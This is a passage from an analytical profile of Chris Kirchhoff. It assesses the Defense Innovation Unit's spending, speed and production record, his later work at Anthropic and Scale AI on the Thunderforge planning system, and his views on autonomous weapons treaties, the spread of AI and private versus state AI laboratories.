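Official figures make it possible to separate contract values from actual spending. The value of a production contract is usually the most that the military may spend, and it can spend far less. The Army, for example, gave Microsoft a production agreement worth up to $21.9 billion for augmented-reality headsets. It cut the programme back after technical problems, and by April 2025 it had committed about $1.4 billion.

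The table draws on the Defense Innovation Unit's *FY 2023 Annual Report*, testimony by its then director, Doug Beck, and two 2025 audits by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal spending for Congress. The audits are *Defense Innovation Unit* and *Other Transaction Agreements*. Beck gave the testimony, *Prepared Remarks by Douglas A. Beck*, to a House subcommittee in May 2025, although its cover is dated 2024. The years in the table are fiscal years, which begin in October.

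| What the figure counts | Period | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIU trial awards (450) | 2016 to 2023 | $1.7 billion | GAO |
| DIU trial awards (531) | 2016 to 2024 | $2.4 billion | Beck |
| Ceilings of production contracts after DIU trials (62) | 2016 to 2023 | $5.5 billion | Defense Innovation Unit |
| Trials under other transactions, whole Pentagon | 2021 to 2024 | $56.3 billion | GAO |
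| Production under other transactions, whole Pentagon | 2021 to 2024 | $6.6 billion | GAO |

DIU's trial awards and production ceilings up to 2023 add up to $7.2 billion, about a tenth of the claimed $70 billion. DIU's customers elsewhere in the military also provided more than 90 percent of the money for its trials. The $70 billion is therefore probably an estimate of the whole Pentagon's spending through other transactions, which came to $62.9 billion in just the four years to 2024.

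Much of that money had little to do with DIUx's procedure or with start-ups. About half of the spending on trials went through consortia, in which a managing organisation sends requests for proposals to its members. Lockheed Martin received $3.1 billion under other transactions and Northrop Grumman $2.7 billion. Another $3.4 billion went to the Army's work on the Covid-19 response in 2021. The Pentagon recorded that at least one nontraditional contractor had a significant role in agreements that accounted for 94 percent of the money, but it does not know how much those companies received.

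This figure is easy to confuse with one in DIU's annual report, where Beck wrote that the office's trials had "attracted more than $68B of private investment". That money came from investors, not Pentagon purchases, and many of the investors might have invested anyway.

DIUx still influenced how the Pentagon buys. The department's annual spending through other transactions grew from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024, and other military offices copied DIUx's model. In March 2025 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth made other transactions and commercial solutions openings the default for much of the Pentagon's software buying. But Congress had widened the legal authority before DIUx used it, and the pandemic and the consortia also added to the total. It is fair to say that DIUx helped popularise a method the Pentagon now uses for billions of dollars of purchases, but the figures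 do not justify crediting the office, let alone Kirchhoff, with $70 billion.

### Speed and production

DIU has not kept up the two-month average of its first agreements. GAO found that 85 percent of the awards from 2016 to 2023 missed the 90-day goal, and that awards took about 172 days on average. DIU told the auditors that it would keep the goal as an ideal but could not achieve it soon. Still, six months is much shorter than the time Kirchhoff gives for large ordinary contracts.

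DIU reported that 51 percent of its projects had led to production, but this counts only projects in which at least one trial was complete. The 62 successful agreements were 14 percent of all 450, though this figure understates DIU's success because many trials were still running and DIU often tests several companies' products for one need. DIU officials told GAO that a success rate of about half reflected a reasonable level of risk, and that a product can work well and still not reach production because the military has no long-term money for it.

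Successful projects can also be slow. Two companies finished testing small underwater drones for the Navy in 2019, but the Navy did not award a production contract until 2023. The contract went to Huntington Ingalls, one of the country's largest military shipbuilders. It was an unusual DIU supplier, since 87 percent of the companies with DIU awards were nontraditional contractors and 80 percent were small businesses.

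Outside DIU, the shortcut that Lauren Dailey found in section 815 may matter less for large weapons. GAO examined 18 weapon projects that had used other transactions for trials. Only two planned to use the shortcut. Ten had moved or planned to move to ordinary contracts, partly because officials wanted a clearer view of the contractor's costs. These were mostly large missile, artillery and satellite projects, so they are weaker evidence about cheap drones or software. The Pentagon's own records are too inaccurate to show how often trials lead to ordinary contracts. It reported 48 ordinary production contracts that had followed such trials in 2023, but GAO found that only seven had done so.

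Bill LaPlante, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer under President Biden, made the best-known objection to offices like DIU. In a November 2022 talk, transcribed in Acquisition Talk's *Getting Weapons into Production with USD AS Bill LaPlante* (2022), he said the war in Ukraine had shown that production was what mattered. He recalled a group going through a thick book of plans for the military's Strategic Command to find its essential functions. They got nowhere until someone suggested pretending that war had broken out, which let them rule out most of the book. He said anyone who hears an exciting story about DIU or an other transaction should ask when the product will enter production, in what numbers, at what unit cost and how it would work against China. He did not care whether it contained AI or quantum technology.

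ChinaTalk put this view to Kirchhoff in 2024, along with a prediction by Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, that advanced AI could be a decisive military technology. Kirchhoff saw a tension between the two views but thought both had some merit. He said traditional weapons still mattered greatly, but on a visit to Ukraine he had been astonished by the digital systems that soldiers had built around artillery, tanks and trenches. He expected new military power to come from combining traditional weapons with digital systems.

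This is a good answer to LaPlante's dismissal of AI, but it doesn't address his questions about numbers and cost. Elsewhere Kirchhoff has come close to agreeing with him. He told ChinaTalk that the Pentagon is not good at getting new technology to work at scale. In a 2023 chapter for a Hoover Institution book on defence budgets, he noted that a Pentagon fund for moving new technology into use quickly had recently given only one of ten awards to a company backed by venture capital, and wrote that Carter had hoped for more.

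DIU's leaders accepted much of the criticism. In DIU 3.0, a plan announced in August 2023, they acknowledged that the office's earlier work had had limited effect and shifted its focus to producing technology in quantity for the military's most serious needs. William Russell, who directed GAO's audit, told DefenseScoop (2025) that DIU had shown it could prototype and deliver quickly but needed goals and measures for production. DIU had planned to set them by February 2024 but still had none in September 2024. It agreed with GAO's recommendations.

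Replicator was the main test of the new approach. The Pentagon launched it in August 2023 to deliver new weapons within 24 months, and DIU helped to lead it. Beck told Congress in May 2025 that the military would begin to field several thousand unmanned systems that summer. As a smaller example, he said DIU had put $15 million into drones for Army companies of up to 200 soldiers, and that the first ones reached units six months after the idea was conceived. Members of the small team that started Replicator argue in an account for the Belfer Center that its approach and funding have survived the change of administration. Both sources had a stake in the programme's success.

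### DIU after Kirchhoff

Kirchhoff says DIU began to struggle soon after Carter left office in January 2017, although Carter's successor, James Mattis, supported it. Shah left in February 2018. That year the Pentagon dropped "experimental" from the office's name, but also ended its direct reporting line to the secretary and placed it under the official in charge of research and engineering. Michael Brown, a former chief executive of the software company Symantec, ran DIU from September 2018 to September 2022.

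The office's standing recovered in April 2023, when Secretary of Defense Lloyd Austin brought it back under his direct control and appointed Beck, an Apple executive and Navy reservist, to lead it. Congress wrote the arrangement into law that December. The combined budget of the office and its two smaller sister organisations grew from $87 million in 2022 to $185 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024. Congress added about $589 million of the 2024 budget, beyond the Pentagon's request, to get products into use.

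The Defense Innovation Board thought this was still too little. Albon (2025) reported in *Trump's Pentagon should expand innovation hub, tech panel says* that the board wanted DIU to guide new suppliers from first contact to production, and judged that the office lacked the staff and infrastructure to do so.

Beck resigned in August 2025. Albon (2025) reported in *Defense Innovation Unit head Doug Beck resigns* that the circumstances were unclear and that DIU would not comment. The same month, the head of the Air Force announced an early retirement and Hegseth dismissed the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, ran DIU until Owen West became director on 2 March 2026. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, West took over an office with about $979 million for 2026 and permanent status within the department.

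West cut DIU's technology portfolios from seven, which included energy, space and cyber security, to three, covering drones, autonomous warfare and "kill webs", networks that connect sensors to weapons. Vincent (2026) reported in *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes 'leave of absence'* that West took leave in October 2026 to run the Pentagon's unmanned systems portfolio and help set up its new Autonomous Warfare Command. His deputy, Travis Metz, became acting director. Metz had spent 25 years in venture capital and private equity and led the Pentagon's billion-dollar programme to buy drones. He reports directly to Hegseth, just as the partners in 2016 had wanted to report directly to Carter.

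## Work after government and views on military AI

### Later posts

Kirchhoff left DIUx in 2017 and spent the next semester teaching undergraduates at Harvard. He told ChinaTalk that his thirteen years in government had been exceptional but exhausting, and that he used to get an email before every American drone strike. When Joe Biden chose Ron Klain, the former Ebola coordinator, as his chief of staff in late 2020, Kirchhoff was tempted to return to government but decided against it.

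Kirchhoff's own website is the main source on his work for Eric Schmidt. In *About me*, he writes that he helped Schmidt's philanthropy grow from 10 to 100 people, with $1 billion in programmes. He gives no dates and does not say how much he contributed to this growth. He also calls Schmidt the "Google CEO", although Schmidt left that post in 2011.

Schmidt chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body that Congress created in 2018. Kirchhoff says he "got a chance to serve on" it, which overstates his role. The commission's *Final Report Executive Summary* names all 15 commissioners, and he is not among them. Its *Staff List* puts him under "Outside Contributors" rather than staff, along with Raj Shah and more than 50 others.

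He also continued to advise DIU, according to his undated Lawfare biography. It is unclear whether he stopped when he joined Scale AI, which had a DIU contract.

In spring 2024 Kirchhoff held a policy residency of a few months at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. He worked on AI safety and national security, partly with the Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities. He said on Conversations with Tyler that he came away "incredibly enchanted by generative AI" and could not believe what was coming soon.

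Kirchhoff's next known employer was Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI models and builds applications for companies and governments. He announced the move in an undated post on the company's website. The post quotes Dan Caine as chairman of the Joint Chiefs, so Kirchhoff cannot have finished it before April 2025, when Caine took office. The latest dated evidence that Kirchhoff worked there is a December 2025 interview, Axios' *Chris Kirchhoff*. Scale AI (2026) has since announced that Francis deSouza would become chief executive on 10 August 2026, after more than a year under an interim head. It is therefore uncertain whether Kirchhoff still works there.

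### Thunderforge

At Scale, Kirchhoff has promoted Thunderforge, an AI system that helps military headquarters plan operations. DIU announced a prototype contract for it in March 2025. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the system combines Scale's AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) with language models from Microsoft and Anduril's Lattice software, which merges data from drones and other sensors. DIU did not disclose the contract's value, according to Defense One. The first users are Indo-Pacific Command and European Command, the headquarters that would run an American war against China or Russia.

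Their staffs have to design campaigns, divide forces and supplies across a whole region and judge how a conflict is going. Kirchhoff describes several agents analysing a problem in parallel, using analytic tools and collections of military models and simulations. Thunderforge is a planning tool and does not attack targets, so it is not an autonomous weapon. It could still contribute to a bad decision if officers accepted its plans without checking them.

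The best evidence that it works comes from a test by a defence research organisation. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of a Breaking Defense item, planning teams finished mission analysis 36 percent faster than control groups, with results of equal or better quality. The summary does not name the tester, and much of it describes an eBook from Scale AI. In its advertisement for that eBook, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, Scale promises to cut "strategic and operational planning time" by 36 percent. That is a larger claim, because mission analysis is only one of seven steps in American joint planning. If mission analysis took a fifth of the total time, a 36 percent cut would shorten planning by about 7 percent.

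In his post, Kirchhoff calls Scale's work on Thunderforge "the most important project in national security today". He wrote it as a Scale employee and ended by inviting readers to apply for jobs, so the post is closer to advertising than to an assessment.

### What Kirchhoff took from Ukraine

A visit to Ukraine with Shah in October 2023 did much to shape Kirchhoff's views on autonomous weapons. He told Conversations with Tyler that the country had almost 300 companies working faster than Western drone makers. Garage workshops could change a drone's software overnight to get around new Russian jamming. Soldiers combined surveillance drone images with other sensor data to direct attack drones, much as the US Air Force manages a battle, but at a tiny fraction of the cost.

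In July 2024 Kirchhoff told Gates Cambridge that Russian drones had destroyed a quarter of the 31 Abrams tanks that the United States had given Ukraine, that Ukraine had withdrawn the rest, and that this "foretells the end of a century of manned mechanised warfare". He was more careful with the Council on Foreign Relations, where he said that drones had "destroyed or disabled" a quarter of the tanks and that this "could be" the end of such warfare.

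The Associated Press had reported the withdrawal in April 2024, when Ukraine had lost five of the tanks, or about a sixth. American officials called the withdrawal a chance to change tactics, and the Ukrainian brigade that used the tanks denied withdrawing them. Abrams tanks later fought in Russia's Kursk region, and Australia gave Ukraine 49 more. The US Army is developing a lighter successor. The bolder forecast has therefore failed so far, but a weaker version has held up well, since drones have made it very dangerous to bring a tank close to the front and crews often fire from further back.

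The episode is also weaker evidence for autonomy than Kirchhoff suggests. Most of the attack drones over Ukraine in early 2024 had a human pilot who steered by video. Hamas also used remotely piloted quadcopters in October 2023 to knock out the generators of Israel's border towers, an attack that Kirchhoff cites as evidence that "autonomous weapons systems are going global". Both cases show the power of cheap drones. Jamming is the better argument for autonomy, because a drone that can find its own target keeps working after it loses contact with its pilot.

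### Can a treaty limit autonomous weapons?

While in government, Kirchhoff sat in on White House meetings with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who campaigns against autonomous weapons. Kirchhoff said on Conversations with Tyler that he greatly respects Russell as a technologist, but that Russell argued "without any sense of the literature on strategic stability". As Kirchhoff reads that literature, nuclear weapons have made war between great powers less common, so it can be stabilising for rivals to have the same technology.

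He then argues that inspectors can check nuclear disarmament because making a bomb takes specialised equipment. He says they can check chemical and biological weapons "a little bit" but cannot check software. In his view, a country that gave up autonomous weapons would never know whether its rivals had done the same, and it would lose in a war. He adds that a successful campaign to pause military AI would have left "us" in greater danger in Ukraine. When Gates Cambridge asked whether states could de-escalate the AI arms race, he called AI weapons "awful things" but again said that a country without them would lose.

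This is an argument against disarming alone, but Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of groups including Human Rights Watch, wants a binding treaty that would apply to every country that joined it. In 2015 Russell helped organise an open letter in which thousands of AI researchers warned that autonomous weapons would be cheap, would need no rare materials and would soon reach terrorists and dictators. He has since stressed that a small group could launch them in huge numbers, because each weapon does not need its own operator. Deterrence between great powers does not address this danger, because threats of retaliation do little against attackers whom nobody can identify.

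Kirchhoff's point about verification partly closes the gap, because if nobody can detect cheating, a state that obeys a treaty may in practice be disarming alone. Autonomy is also unusually easy to hide, since a drone that needs a pilot's approval today could choose its own targets after a software update. In 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence opposed a global ban for similar reasons, and expected Russia and China to break one.

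But some treaties have been useful without inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it on a huge scale, which supports Kirchhoff's argument. Yet the treaty also helped to make such weapons illegitimate, and few states are now suspected of having them. A 1995 agreement against blinding lasers has held up fairly well, though those lasers were never very valuable in war. Autonomous weapons are far more useful, so a total ban on them would be fragile. Kirchhoff's argument doesn't rule out narrower rules, which might survive, especially if they covered things that outsiders can observe, such as the sale of small drones designed to kill people.

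His comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker. Nuclear deterrence works because a country can strike back even after a surprise attack, so neither side gains by going first. But Kirchhoff says drones mainly favour the attacker and help "anybody looking to defeat a conventional military". The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that war becomes more likely when attacking is easier than defending. If Kirchhoff is right about drones, two equally armed rivals could each have a reason to strike first.

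Governments have since moved slightly towards the campaigners. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with Russia voting against, to hold further consultations on autonomous weapons. In November 2026 the UN decided to start drafting rules, though the United States and Russia have both resisted binding ones. The decision suggests that many governments think some rules are worth having even if verification is hard, but it does not solve the problem Kirchhoff raised.

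The Pentagon is still building the weapons. Trevithick (2026), in *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*, reported that a new autonomous warfare command should start work in late 2027 and will develop autonomous and robotic systems across the armed services. The plan is close to what Kirchhoff recommended in 2024.

### Accidental war and unreliable systems

Kirchhoff does see dangers in these weapons. When the Council on Foreign Relations asked whether the United States might end up with a way of fighting that it could not control well, he called this "very much an open question". Where an enemy jams communications, commanders have to decide in advance how their machines will behave. He warned that it is sometimes too easy to start a war by accident, citing the Gulf of Tonkin. In August 1964 the crews of American destroyers misread their instruments in the dark and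 reported a second North Vietnamese attack, which almost certainly never happened. Congress authorised force in Vietnam within days. Some people on board came to doubt the reports, but an autonomous system that made the same mistake might return fire before anyone had time to question it.

Kirchhoff sounded more relaxed in December 2025, when he told Axios that he doesn't "worry about the killer robots quite yet" because it is very difficult to build AI systems that work reliably. This is reassuring only if armed forces wait for reliable systems. A country that believes it will lose without autonomous weapons has a strong reason not to wait, and an unreliable weapon is more likely to cause the kind of accident he had warned about.

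Kirchhoff told Axios that the real question is when autonomous systems will provide "a layer of deterrence that we don't have today". In 2024 he had presented deterrence as the main reason to build autonomous weapons. His comment to Axios is more modest because it treats that deterrence as still to come.

### Gradual spread or sudden advantage

Kirchhoff disagrees with the many people in AI companies who, in 2024, were comparing their work to the atomic bomb. He said on Conversations with Tyler that everybody at the leading laboratories had gone to see the film *Oppenheimer* the summer before. A country either has a nuclear bomb or does not, but he expects AI to spread through the commercial economy, with countries differing in how recent their models are, as people do with their phones. He therefore doesn't expect any state to gain so much power so suddenly that a rival feels it must attack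 before it is too late, and he thinks governments would have time to find a new balance.

He made a related argument to the Council on Foreign Relations. The market for microelectronics is global, he said, and more than 90 percent of the technology in one of the most advanced American destroyers is available around the world, so American advantages will be thin and temporary.

Alexandr Wang, who founded Scale and led it until June 2025, expected a much more abrupt change. In remarks that ChinaTalk read to Kirchhoff, Wang said advanced AI could hack better than any human, direct swarms of drones and develop biological weapons. He said it might also neutralise an enemy's nuclear arsenal, so that nuclear deterrence would no longer matter much. He compared the technology to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs.

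Both views can be right about how AI improves, because a model can get better in small steps and still cross a threshold that matters enormously. For example, a country might gradually get better at finding an enemy's submarines for years with little effect, but once it could find all of them at the same time, it could threaten to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces in a first strike. Whether states have time to adjust also depends on how fast the leaders in AI improve, which can't be determined from the wide availability of last year's models.

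Kirchhoff allowed for this in his interview on Conversations with Tyler. He said that if AI from 2027 could beat AI from 2026 on the battlefield, the Pentagon had better buy from the commercial market. On that assumption, a one-year lead could decide a battle. He also warned that China's military laboratories are free of the censorship that slows its public chatbots, so China could lag in consumer AI without lagging in military AI. His argument is sound as a description of how AI spreads, but much weaker as a reason to expect a stable balance of power.

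### Private laboratories and the state

In 2024, Kirchhoff opposed government ownership of the laboratories that develop AI, which the government might want because of AI's importance to national security. He said former employees of companies such as OpenAI were arguing for a larger government role. He was probably thinking of Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose *Situational Awareness* had appeared that June.

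Aschenbrenner predicted that the American government would take charge of the most advanced AI within a few years, and thought this was necessary. He believed that start-ups could not protect their models from Chinese spies, and that company executives should not be left in charge of such a powerful technology. He thought a state project would have military-grade security and a clear chain of command, and could slow down for safety without losing customers to a competitor.

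Kirchhoff's reply was mostly about talent and speed. He called the government's national laboratories "a place where good science goes to die", although he said they do some things very well. He bet that Google publishes more peer-reviewed papers than the laboratories do, but offered no figures. DIU had struggled to hire AI engineers at half the salary a technology company would pay. On security, he wanted the FBI and the intelligence agencies to help companies defend themselves, as they had in the cyber programme he worked on at the Pentagon.

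Kirchhoff offered commercial spaceflight as a possible model, and credited the idea to Michael Page, a colleague at Anthropic. He had worked on the Columbia investigation and knew that the shuttle had 5,100 critical points of failure, so he expected private companies such as SpaceX to fail. But SpaceX eventually launched more safely and far more cheaply than the government. He asked whether the government could likewise attach private AI companies to itself, with "minimal engineering oversight", instead of developing AI in-house.

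NASA's oversight of SpaceX was substantial. The agency set safety requirements for the capsule that carries its astronauts, reviewed the design and certified it before regular flights. It also paid Boeing to build a second capsule, whose first crewed flight was in trouble while Kirchhoff was giving these interviews. NASA eventually brought that capsule back empty and flew its crew home with SpaceX. The spaceflight model therefore depended on a government customer that knew enough to refuse an unsafe product. A stolen AI model could also be used against anyone, whereas a failed rocket mostly endangers the people on board or nearby.

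According to Small Wars Journal (2026), Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth demanded in February 2026 that Anthropic allow unrestricted use of Claude, including for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out its products, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. In September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the transfer of classified work was nearly complete.

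Kirchhoff had left Anthropic about two years before the dispute. The dispute gives some support to both sides of the argument about ownership. The Pentagon could turn to other suppliers because it was buying from a competitive market, as Kirchhoff wanted. But a private company had also limited how the military could use an important technology, which is a problem for anyone who thinks elected governments should set such limits. A supporter of limits on military AI might see the company's refusal as a reason to keep the laboratories private.

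Kirchhoff has said less about regulation. He told Conversations with Tyler that he was "firmly in favor" of letting technology with both civilian and military uses spread as far as possible, since a model that solves military problems might also help cure cancer. He said security officials tend to favour restrictions, so economists and trade experts should take part in the government's decisions. In a Gates Cambridge interview in December 2025, he spoke of "serious, maybe existential risks" from technology in warfare, but was optimistic that designers could build controls into it. He did not describe these controls. Anyone with a copy of an openly released model can often remove its safeguards, so built-in controls are likely to work best when a company keeps the model on its own computers.

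In the same interview he questioned the lack of regulation of large technology companies in the United States and called the contrast with Europe "an interesting experiment" that would show the advantages and drawbacks of each approach. Comparing the two is a reasonable way to learn about ordinary harms, such as unfair automated decisions, but a poor way to learn about existential risks, because a disaster caused by one country's lax rules could affect every other country. The comparison will also show little about military AI, since the European Union's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.
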